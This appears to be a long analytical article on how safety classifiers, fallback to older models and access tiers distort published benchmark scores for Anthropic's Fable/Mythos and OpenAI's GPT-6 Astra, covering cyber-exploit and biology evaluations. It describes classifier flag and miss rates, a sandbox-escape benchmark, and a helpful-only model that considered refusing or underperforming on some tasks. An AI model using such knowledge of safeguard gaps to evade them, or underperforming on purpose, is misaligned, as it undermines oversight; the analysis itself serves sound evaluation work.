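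Chance could also account for the shortfall. If the trials are independent, the difference between the predicted 86.9% and the measured 84.3% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A difference of 2.6 points or more in either direction would then occur about 23% of the time if switching did not lower the score and the flagged tasks were typical.

The real noise is probably lower, because models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so results on those tasks vary little between runs. If the variance were half the maximum, a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. But differences between computing setups can add noise that this calculation leaves out. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81% with mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic measured 83% with the same harness and effort setting.

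The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Either a wider gap on flagged tasks or moderately bad luck would be enough to explain the totals, even if switching models did no harm, so it would be a mistake to quote 17.7 points as the loss from switching. Results for each task would let a reader compare the flagged tasks that Opus 4.8 attempted from the beginning with those it took over from Fable 5. Clearly better results from the beginning would show that switching hurt performance, while equally bad results both times would show that the tasks were the problem.

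### Which product gets the score

For most benchmarks, Anthropic published a score for only one of the two products. The summary table in the June system card has 26 rows of results, with separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Four rows have scores for both, 15 only for Mythos 5, and 7 only for Fable 5. The fifth benchmark with scores for both, Toolathlon, appears later in the card. Anthropic says it reports either the model's underlying capabilities or the public's experience "depending on context".

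Whether the card gives a score for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 seems to depend mostly on who ran the test. At least six of the seven scores given only for Fable 5 came from outside organisations, such as Surge AI, Zapier and Databricks, which presumably tested the model available to them. Most of the scores given only for Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's own tests. According to a caption, Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8, which makes some of them slightly lower, but the card gives a flag rate only for Terminal-Bench.

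Anthropic's launch post divides the results by subject instead. It attributes the advances in software engineering, office work, vision and memory to Fable 5, and those in drug design, molecular biology and genomics to Mythos 5. This is sensible because so many biology requests fall back. But the post also describes Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks, while the system card's summary table has a Fable 5 score in only 11 of its 26 rows. For the other 15, a reader has to assume that Fable 5 would do as well as Mythos 5, which is probably untrue for the two that are biology tests.

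Some scores for the two models don't isolate the effect of the safeguards because the models were tested under different conditions. On OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic reports 67.1% for Mythos 5 and 57.9% for Fable 5. Mythos 5 worked from extracted text in Anthropic's harness, while Fable 5 read images of the pages in a test by Databricks, which created the benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% in the first setup and 48.1% in the second, so the change of setup alone could account for the 9-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

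The name "Mythos 5" on a score doesn't guarantee that all the safeguard classifiers were off. In June, Anthropic wrote that it had run Mythos 5 on OfficeQA in the production configuration "including safeguards classifiers". In September, it repeated the same two OfficeQA scores but wrote that it had run the model without the safeguards applied to the public products. The statements conflict unless they refer to different classifiers. The effect on the scores may be small, since OfficeQA's questions about Treasury documents are unlikely to trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier.

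### One column for two products

In the September system card, Anthropic merged the columns for Fable and Mythos. The summary table has one column for "Claude Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1" and one for "Claude Fable 5/Mythos 5", usually with a single score in each cell. The text identifies the product behind most of the newer scores, but for older results the caption refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 system card.

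The shared column makes it hard to interpret a change between the two cards. In June, Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The September entry for "Fable 5/Mythos 5" is 86.6%, and the table doesn't show which product it describes. The SWE-bench Pro entry in the same column is 80%, which was Fable 5's score in June, so the 86.6% may be Fable 5's too. If it is, and Anthropic ran both tests the same way, the safeguards lowered the score by 5.6 points, more than in any of the five published pairs. But a change to the harness or the scoring could also explain the drop.

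The September card also treats flagged tasks differently from one benchmark to the next, and the conditions for the comparison models vary too.

| Benchmark | When a classifier flags Fable 5.1's work | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | The task scores zero | Fable 5's flagged tasks also score zero |
| OfficeQA | Opus 5 takes over for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity | Opus 5 has its own safeguards and fallback; Mythos 5 runs without the public safeguards |
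| Toolathlon-Verified | Opus 4.8 takes over, or the trial ends and counts as a failure | All run without safety classifiers or fallback |

Fable 5.1's OSWorld 2.0 score therefore counts refusals as failures, while its OfficeQA score is blended. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards probably lowered the OSWorld 2.0 score but doesn't give the number of affected tasks, so readers can't calculate by how much.

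The results on Toolathlon-Verified, a revised version of the June benchmark, are detailed enough to put bounds on the safeguards' effect. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its 324 trials, compared with 80.6% for Opus 5 and 79.9% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in 11 of Fable 5.1's trials, and the classifiers ended another four early. If those four had all succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, still below Opus 4.8.

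The 11 trials with fallback widen the range. If Fable 5.1 would have solved all 15 affected trials, and Opus 4.8 failed all 11 it took over, the underlying model's score would be 82.4%. If Fable 5.1 would have solved none of the 15, and Opus 4.8 solved all 11, the score would be 74.4%. Both Opus models' scores lie inside this range, so the table isn't enough to determine whether Fable 5.1's weights are better or worse than those of the older models at this work, even though the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of the trials.

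Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only general benchmark in the September summary for which Anthropic gives the two new products separate scores. On its 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is less likely than the June gap to be due to chance. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the new model's lead over it.

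Anthropic didn't publish a flag rate for this test. Fallback can't change a score by more than the flag rate, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 5.1% of trials unless part of the gap is noise. The true rate may be much higher. If the flagged trials were typical and Opus 5 took over all of them, the classifiers would have had to flag 59% of trials to produce the gap. A lower rate would mean that fallback again lowered scores on flagged trials by more than the overall gap between the models. That could happen because flagged cybersecurity work went to the older Opus 4.8, whose score on this version Anthropic doesn't report.

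The two pairs of Terminal-Bench scores can't be averaged into one estimate of how much the safeguards lower scores, because the tasks, the effort setting, the classifiers and one of the fallback models had changed by September. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch and allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Outsiders can repeat only the Fable test in each pair. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, while Anthropic measured 42.0%, a difference about as large as the unexplained shortfall in June. Anthropic's summary table gives the older pair's result as "42% (45%)". If the table follows the same format as for the newer pair, the 45% should be Mythos 5's score, but the text never states that score. The 45% is also within about half a point of the leaderboard's result for Fable 5.

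## Cybersecurity evaluations with safeguards off, falling back or blocking

On Terminal-Bench, a general test, the classifiers flagged about a fifth of the trials. On tests that consist entirely of hacking, they flag nearly everything, so Fable 5's score depends on how the safeguards are set. With the safeguards off, the score is Mythos 5's. With fallback to Opus 4.8, it should be close to Opus 4.8's. If the system blocks flagged responses without falling back, the score is close to zero.

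In its June system card, Anthropic gives cyber scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but none for Fable 5. It describes a two-stage cyber safeguard for Fable 5. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because those allow large-scale abuse. The safeguard deliberately covers dual-use work, so it can also stop a security team testing its own systems.

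### Four tests of finding and exploiting flaws

The card's four cyber benchmarks concern software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to crash a program or take control of it. An exploit is the code that does this. Triggering a crash is usually much easier than turning the crash into control of the program, and the benchmarks weight the two differently.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
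|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 of 16 checkpoints | 5.56 of 16 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a full exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a general description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without clues and gain some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |

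ExploitBench covers 41 flaws. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks then award up to 16 capability flags, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 in a single uninterrupted attempt. The 10.75 in the table comes from a second version of the test, where the harness prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

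The Firefox test starts from crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, found in version 147 of the browser. The model being tested has to choose a usable crash and develop it into an exploit that copies a secret to another directory. The target is the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox and other defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 22.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and each model attempts every task once. OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, with about 830 starting points in fully patched open-source software. On the easiest OSS-Fuzz standard, causing any memory-safety crash, Mythos 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.5%.

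### Where the wrong label matters

Suppose a leaderboard lists Mythos 5's score under the name of Fable 5, the product on sale, which falls back to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers flag a request. If the classifiers flag every trial and the fallback performs exactly as Opus 4.8 does alone, the listed score is too high by the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which is 79.6 points on Firefox 147. Readers would conclude that the product writes a working exploit nearly every time, when it rarely does.

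The same mistake adds 5.7 points to the CyberGym score, or about 86 of 1,507 tasks. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, but a reader who confused the two products would still roughly understand what each can do.

The difference arises because the benchmarks give credit at different stages of an attack. Opus 4.8 can usually trigger a flaw that someone has described to it, and CyberGym requires little more. Anthropic reports that on Firefox 147, Opus 4.8 often gains control of the processor's registers, a step towards running its own code, but rarely achieves a full exploit, while Mythos 5 usually does. The scores of 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8 count only full exploits, so they exclude Opus 4.8's partial successes. ExploitBench also gives credit for intermediate steps, and Mythos 5 reaches 67% of its checkpoints, compared with 35% for Opus 4.8.

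Confusing fallback with blocking produces the opposite pattern. If blocking reduces every score to about zero, fallback raises them by about 9 points on Firefox 147 and 78 points on CyberGym. The API does not fall back by default, so a developer using the default settings would see Fable 5 fail at CyberGym tasks that Opus 4.8 can mostly do.

### How close fallback comes to Opus 4.8

Anthropic writes that Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8". It infers this from the classifiers, which it says "consistently fire across all tested cyber capability evaluations". It gives a count only for ExploitBench, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average.

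The total of 410 is 41 flaws times five attempts times two versions of the test, which matches the size of Mythos 5's run. Anthropic may have let the classifiers monitor that run without intervening, in which case these episodes involved no fallback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a test that used safeguards this way, in "observation-only mode". The total could also come from a separate run of Fable 5 with the same number of attempts, but Anthropic published no score from such a run.

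The first flag came after 27 turns on average, so the classifiers did not usually react to the task description alone. In a run with fallback, Fable 5 would have done some of the work before Opus 4.8 took over. It would usually have worked for only a small part of the 300-turn limit. Given the average of 27, at most 18% of the flagged episodes can have reached turn 150 before the first flag.

A short head start from Fable 5 may add little to the score. Early in an episode, Fable 5 is likely to be reading the patch and trying to trigger the flaw, which Opus 4.8 can often do itself. But if Fable 5 has already built most of an exploit when the classifier triggers, the hardest part for Opus 4.8 is mostly done. Anthropic doesn't report how many checkpoints Fable 5 had reached by the first flag, which would show how much the head start helped.

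Attempts that the classifiers miss could also raise the score. At a miss rate of 0.7% (three unflagged episodes out of 410), Fable 5 would score about 9.4% on Firefox 147 instead of 8.8%, assuming the missed trials are typical. If the classifiers missed a tenth of the trials, Fable 5 would score nearly 17%, almost twice Opus 4.8's score. The same miss rate on CyberGym would add less than 0.6 points. The claim of near-identical performance therefore holds only if the classifiers flag nearly every trial on Firefox 147, and Anthropic doesn't publish a flag rate for that test.

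A security benchmark score can still reflect a mixture of models, as the SRE Bench score did for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was a later product and SRE Bench involves a different kind of task.

The handover might also lower the score, as it may have done on Terminal-Bench. "Nearly identical" is a safe prediction for CyberGym because the two models are so close. The published flag rate supports that prediction fairly well for ExploitBench. For Firefox 147, the prediction is plausible but depends heavily on numbers Anthropic hasn't released.

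### Opus 4.8's own safeguards

Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards that block some requests by default. For dual-use security work, Anthropic recommends using it through the Cyber Verification Program, which suggests the ordinary version may refuse some of it. Opus 4.8's benchmark scores are therefore a good guide to Fable 5 with fallback only if the same safeguards applied in both cases.

Anthropic states that it obtained its ExploitBench results, which include Opus 4.8's, "with all safeguards turned off". For the other three benchmarks, it states only that Mythos 5 ran without safeguards. If Opus 4.8's safeguards were active on Firefox 147, blocks could account for some of its failures. This would be consistent with its tendency to gain register control and get no further, because a classifier that triggers on nearly finished exploits would produce the same pattern.

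ExploitBench is better evidence that Opus 4.8's weakness is real. Without safeguards, the model still reached only about a third of the checkpoints, roughly half as many as Mythos 5. Safeguards might have lowered its 8.8% score on Firefox 147 by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

Opus 4.8's safeguards-off scores may overstate what ordinary customers get when it takes over from Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say that it lifts Opus 4.8's default safeguards in those cases. If they stay on, Opus 4.8 may also refuse part of the work. Those refusals would pull Fable 5's score below Opus 4.8's published results, though any progress Fable 5 made before the switch would raise it.

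### When no model takes over

For its launch post, Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. It reports that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making "any progress on these tasks". The tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, so the result applies only to users who make no such attempts.

This is hard to reconcile with the 27 turns on ExploitBench if the same scoring applied. A model as strong as Mythos 5 could plausibly reach the faulty code, which earns a checkpoint, before the classifiers stopped it. The harness may have given blocked episodes no credit for earlier work, or the classifiers may have triggered sooner on the tasks in the launch post. A test that gives credit only for a finished exploit would avoid this problem, because it would score a blocked attempt as zero however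 far it had got.

The blocked result is still useful as a test of the classifiers. With fallback on, a low score could mean either that the classifiers caught the requests or that Fable 5 was bad at hacking. With no second model to answer blocked requests, the classifiers are the only likely cause of a score below Mythos 5's. But the blocked result doesn't measure how much help a customer with fallback would get from Opus 4.8.

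### Scores for risk assessment and for customers

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards because it considers the underlying model's capability the most relevant to its risk assessment. Assessing risk requires considering what could happen if the safeguards fail, and a score measured with the safeguards working doesn't show that.

Using Fable 5's score would also make the reasoning circular. Anthropic added the new classifiers because Mythos 5 did so well on these tests. If it had assessed Fable 5 with fallback, a result of about 9% on Firefox 147 would have made the model look no more dangerous than Opus 4.8, and the classifiers would have seemed unnecessary. Anthropic added the safeguards even though it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its framework's two cyber risk levels, which is for models that still depend on people to complete large operations.

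The safeguards-off score is also the right one for Project Glasswing partners, who can use Mythos 5 in that form.

A score measured with safeguards off is the wrong one for most other customers. A company that wants an AI system to check whether a reported flaw is exploitable needs the score of the system it will use, with its access level and fallback settings. Fable 5 offers little over Opus 4.8 for this work, and Opus 4.8 with verified access may be better, since Fable 5's classifiers would interrupt the job and the fallback might refuse some of it. Fable 5's score with safeguards on would mislead the same company if it wanted to know how capable an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model might be.

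### UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic reprints its summary. The institute used a set of narrow tasks and three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must chain many steps into a complete attack.

| Range | Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network with weak security | Completed 6 of 10 attempts | Matched by Mythos 5 |
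| Doing Life | Similar network with basic defences | Not completed; got as far as step 21 of 23 | Not completed; slightly more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Not completed; reached 2 of 7 operational milestones | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |

UK AISI found Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview and ahead of GPT-5.5 on the institute's expert-level narrow tasks. It concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The cyber ranges had no active defenders, and the institute gave the model a starting point and an objective. UK AISI expects that a larger token limit would have improved the results.

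UK AISI tested "early checkpoints", meaning versions from before the end of training, while most of Anthropic's own results come from the final version. The summary doesn't say whether these checkpoints had been through harmlessness training. It doesn't mention safeguards either, but six completed attacks would be very unlikely with Fable 5's classifiers blocking responses. The results are therefore best read as safeguards-off scores for slightly different weights from the final version's.

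In the summary, UK AISI calls Mythos 5 more proficient at these attacks than "any other publicly available model we have tested". This could easily mislead, because the public can use these weights only as Fable 5, with its classifiers on, so the comparison doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's published cyber scores raise the same problem. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. At launch, a monitoring system could send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

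OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 90% on CVE-Bench, where the model has to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. It also reports 80% (12 of 15 scenarios) on Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated attacks. A scenario counts as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. OpenAI doesn't state whether the monitor or the routing was active during either test.

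The CVE-Bench score doesn't show which model did the work. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, scored 87%, so routing requests to it would have produced almost the same result. Cyber Range is more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex passed three scenarios that every earlier model in OpenAI's table had failed or not attempted. One of those models would probably have failed them too if it had done all the work, so GPT-5.3-Codex probably did the decisive work in at least one trial of each. But a scenario counts as passed if only one of 16 trials succeeds, so routing could have affected many of the other trials.

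The access that OpenAI gave outside testers also suggests that the monitor was off. UK AISI received early access to the model and, separately, a version with the monitor's second stage set to block. If OpenAI added blocking to test the safeguards, it probably ran its capability tests without blocking. The scores therefore most likely describe the model with monitoring and routing off, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

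Results from Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, are harder to interpret. On vulnerability research and exploitation, the model succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Irregular tested the new model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line tool, and the two older models through a different harness. The lower score could be due to the change of harness, chance, or an active safeguard, which the description of the test doesn't rule out.

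### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI is more explicit about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. *Path to Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench and states that the results shown reflect "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak is OpenAI's scheme for giving vetted users more cyber capability, and Daybreak Blue is the level meant for defensive work.

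OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the access level matters. OpenAI measured how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a range of security tasks under both configurations.

| Task | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised attack testing) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

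Astra completes fewer of these tasks than Sol by default, but more with Daybreak Blue. Its lower default score more likely comes from stricter safeguards than from weaker ability, though a buyer who saw only the default scores might conclude that the new model was slightly worse at security work.

Daybreak Blue does not turn all the safeguards off. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate evaluation of arbitrary cyber requests. Its ExploitBench score therefore describes the product a trusted user gets, with some restrictions still in place. The restrictions can't have lowered that score, since it was 100%, but they could have lowered scores on other tests.

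The system card repeats the ExploitBench result and adds other benchmarks without mentioning an access level for them. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of whether models can break through the kinds of software that isolate AI agents, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on 1. In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra also developed working attacks on a browser and an operating system from previously unreported flaws. The default product's monitor restricts chained exploit development to users with trusted access, so these results almost certainly come from a less restricted configuration. OpenAI could have stated this directly, as it did for one outside group's biology tests, which ran with the production classifiers off.

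The card's updates cover later models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a score for "GPT-6" needs the full model name as well as the access level.

News reports can present a score separately from the configuration it was measured in. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists Astra's scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test with 869 challenges. It also reports that the released version blocks exploit creation. Both points are correct, but readers have to connect them to see that ordinary customers can't get the performance those scores measure.

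### Comparing scores from different companies

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and the 78% that Anthropic gives for Mythos 5 are calculated differently, though the measures have nearly the same name. Both combine the checkpoints a model reaches over several attempts at each flaw. OpenAI counts five attempts and gives full credit if any of them achieves arbitrary code execution. Anthropic counts a random three of its five attempts and doesn't mention the full-credit rule. Mythos 5 achieved full code execution on more than half of the flaws, so OpenAI's method could raise its score.

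OpenAI also warns that Astra's result may be too high because the model could have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. Such prior knowledge would inflate the score whether the safeguards were on or off. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

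Test conditions differ even more clearly on SRE-Bench. OpenAI describes it as a 262-task test of reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. It appears to be the same benchmark on which Vals AI gave Fable 5.1 a blended score of 22.9%. OpenAI reports 99.2% for Astra, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Opus models assisted with about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's tasks, while Astra probably had trusted access. The 76-point gap combines differences in safeguards, fallback, number of attempts and possibly harness, so it doesn't measure how much better Astra's weights are at this work.

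### Running a cyber benchmark through OpenAI's API

An outside evaluator who repeats these tests will meet different safeguards in the API than in Codex, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". The whole organisation can lose access unless the evaluator has labelled its traffic with a separate identifier for each user.

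The order of the tasks therefore affects the score. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 security tasks and loses access after the fortieth. The remaining 60 all fail, including any that the safeguards would have allowed on their own. Running the harmless tasks first would give the same model a higher score. If refusals count as failures, the score from such a run depends partly on when OpenAI withdrew access. The share of tasks that returned errors is also a poor estimate of how many the safeguards flagged.

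OpenAI can also block individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. Two evaluators with different data agreements could therefore get different scores on the same benchmark.

The same model identifier can also refer to different configurations. OpenAI ties trusted access to an approved organisation and project, and an alias can route to different models depending on that approval. A security company with Daybreak Blue and a university without it could request the same model name and get very different results on exploit tasks.

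OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions that the user didn't authorise. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that this monitoring may stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. According to OpenAI's system card, the monitoring doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface and can't automatically pause some stateless requests made through the newer Responses interface. A stopped run may look like an ordinary failure in the final score, so an evaluator needs to record the interface as well as the model, access level and order of tasks.

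## Biology and chemistry evaluations when most requests change model

A customer who never does security work will seldom trigger Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, but at launch the biology classifiers were much harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A question about a blood test could therefore go to Opus 4.8, just as a question about a dangerous virus would.

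Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It went further with Fable 5 because it feared that well-resourced groups would use the model for very risky research, and because models had become better at practical scientific work. The subject of a biology question alone is a poor guide to the asker's intent. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

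The classifiers flagged a large share of the questions in GPQA Diamond and MedQA, even though both are general tests. An evaluator can expect safeguards to intervene on a hacking benchmark but may not expect them to on a general science test.

The older, narrow classifiers still run on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models, so a fallback doesn't guarantee an answer. A question from a hazard test can go from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and be blocked again there. On such a test, Fable 5's score with fallback could be lower than Opus 4.8's score with its safeguards off. On ordinary science questions, the narrow classifiers should make little difference.

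### What a switch to Opus 4.8 costs

BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's own bioinformatics test, gives one measure of the gap between the two models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, it has 99 questions based on real, noisy data. A model might have to work out which organ a set of RNA measurements came from, or which gene researchers had switched off. The model gets bioinformatics software and access to public databases, and the grader marks only its final answer. Each question's author had to show that the data contain enough signal to answer it.

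Up to five experts tried each question. The 76 questions that at least one of them solved form the "human-solvable" set. None solved the other 23, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of those may be impossible. The table shows the reported scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off, Opus 4.8, and the older Mythos Preview.

| Question set | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-solvable (76) | 83.9% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
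| Hard (23) | 46.1% | 40% | 29.6% |

If the classifiers flagged every attempt at the start, Fable 5 with fallback would score about 80% on the first set and 40% on the second, which are 3.5 and 6.1 points below Mythos 5's scores. Under the API's default settings, which have no fallback, it would score zero on both. As on CyberGym, turning fallback on or off would change the score far more than replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5.

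The gap on the hard set may be partly chance. If Anthropic gave each model five attempts per question, as it did for Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 succeeded in 53 of 115 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 46. The standard error of that difference is up to 6.5 points, slightly more than the difference. When Mythos Preview solved a hard question, it typically did so in only one or two of its five attempts, so luck probably affects scores on that set a lot. On the human-solvable set, Mythos Preview nearly always got all five attempts right or none, so scores there should change less in a repeat run.

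Researchers whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8 may lose more in open-ended work, such as forming hypotheses, than in data analysis. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time, without knowing which model had written them. However, the judges worked for Anthropic, which doesn't name the Opus models or give the number of comparisons in the post.

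Anthropic used a test of viral shells to explain why it wanted such broad biology safeguards. The test involved adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genetic material. Dyno Therapeutics had developed modified versions whose properties it hadn't published, and models had to predict how each modification would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. For comparison, Anthropic also tested protein language models, specialised systems that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

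Mythos-class models outperformed the specialised systems by reasoning alone, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. Since the data were unpublished, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But according to Anthropic, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is only weak evidence about the ability to design a whole virus. The result also describes Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5, which would probably have routed the task to Opus 4.8.

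Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. The earlier task was to predict whether a modified shell would assemble, so the two results can't be compared to measure how much the models improved.

### The model versions behind CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.

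In June, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The evidence came from two versions of the model, neither of which was on general sale: the final Mythos 5 and an earlier "helpful-only" version. Anthropic had removed the harmlessness safeguards from the helpful-only version so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

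| Evidence | Threshold | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known biological threats | CB-1 | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe for dangerous help | Both | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Trials in which people planned attack scenarios with the model | CB-2 | Earlier helpful-only version |
| RNA design and viral-shell prediction | CB-2 | Final Mythos 5 |
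| Defensive exercise on a crop disease | Both | Final Mythos 5 |

Anthropic used the final version for the last two kinds of evidence because it didn't expect refusals to lower the results. It didn't directly compare the final and helpful-only versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic thought this was too rare to affect its conclusions.

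The defensive exercise gave the strongest sign of CB-2 capability. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in language models to design a strategy against a hypothetical engineered crop pathogen. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

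Anthropic concludes that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but six teams is a very small sample. If all six were equally good and their ranking were random, at least two generalist teams would beat every specialist team 20% of the time. The exercise also had no teams working without the model. Graders estimated that people without AI tools would have needed 72.5 working days on average to produce the plans, but nobody measured this.

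Evidence from the other trials weighed against the model meeting CB-2. Five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, people with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, but the trial compared just seven chemists with three. The model also made arithmetic errors and was poor at generating new ideas. CB-2 requires replacing an expert through the whole process, so these weaknesses matter more than they would for a tool that saves experts time.

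As with the cyber tests, Fable 5's scores could not have supported either judgement, because Anthropic expected working classifiers to produce poor results however dangerous the underlying model was.

Anthropic's risk assessment also covers attackers who avoid the product. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Someone who stole the weights would not have to run Fable 5's classifiers. Tests of Fable 5 help estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk from ordinary customers, which the assessment covers separately.

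### The August 2026 classifier update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic reported that a classifier update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across its products. The company had consulted internal and external experts and rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content. It then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that harmful and dual-use research would still generally trigger it.

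The update mainly helped with health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic still restricted virology, toxicology and molecular design, and wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5.

Scores reported for "Fable 5" before and after this date therefore describe different systems, even if the weights are the same. The effect can be large when refusals count as failures. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions and scored 79.7%. If a classifier update cut those refusals by 85%, to about 33, and the model answered the questions it no longer refused as accurately as the others, its score would rise to about 94%. A reader could mistake this 14-point rise for an improvement in medical knowledge.

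A blended score would probably change less, since Opus 4.8 was already answering many of the flagged questions correctly. It could still change because Fable 5 answers more of the questions itself and a newer model answers the rest. An answered-only score can also change, because after the update it includes health and textbook questions that it previously left out, and these may be easier or harder than the questions it already covered.

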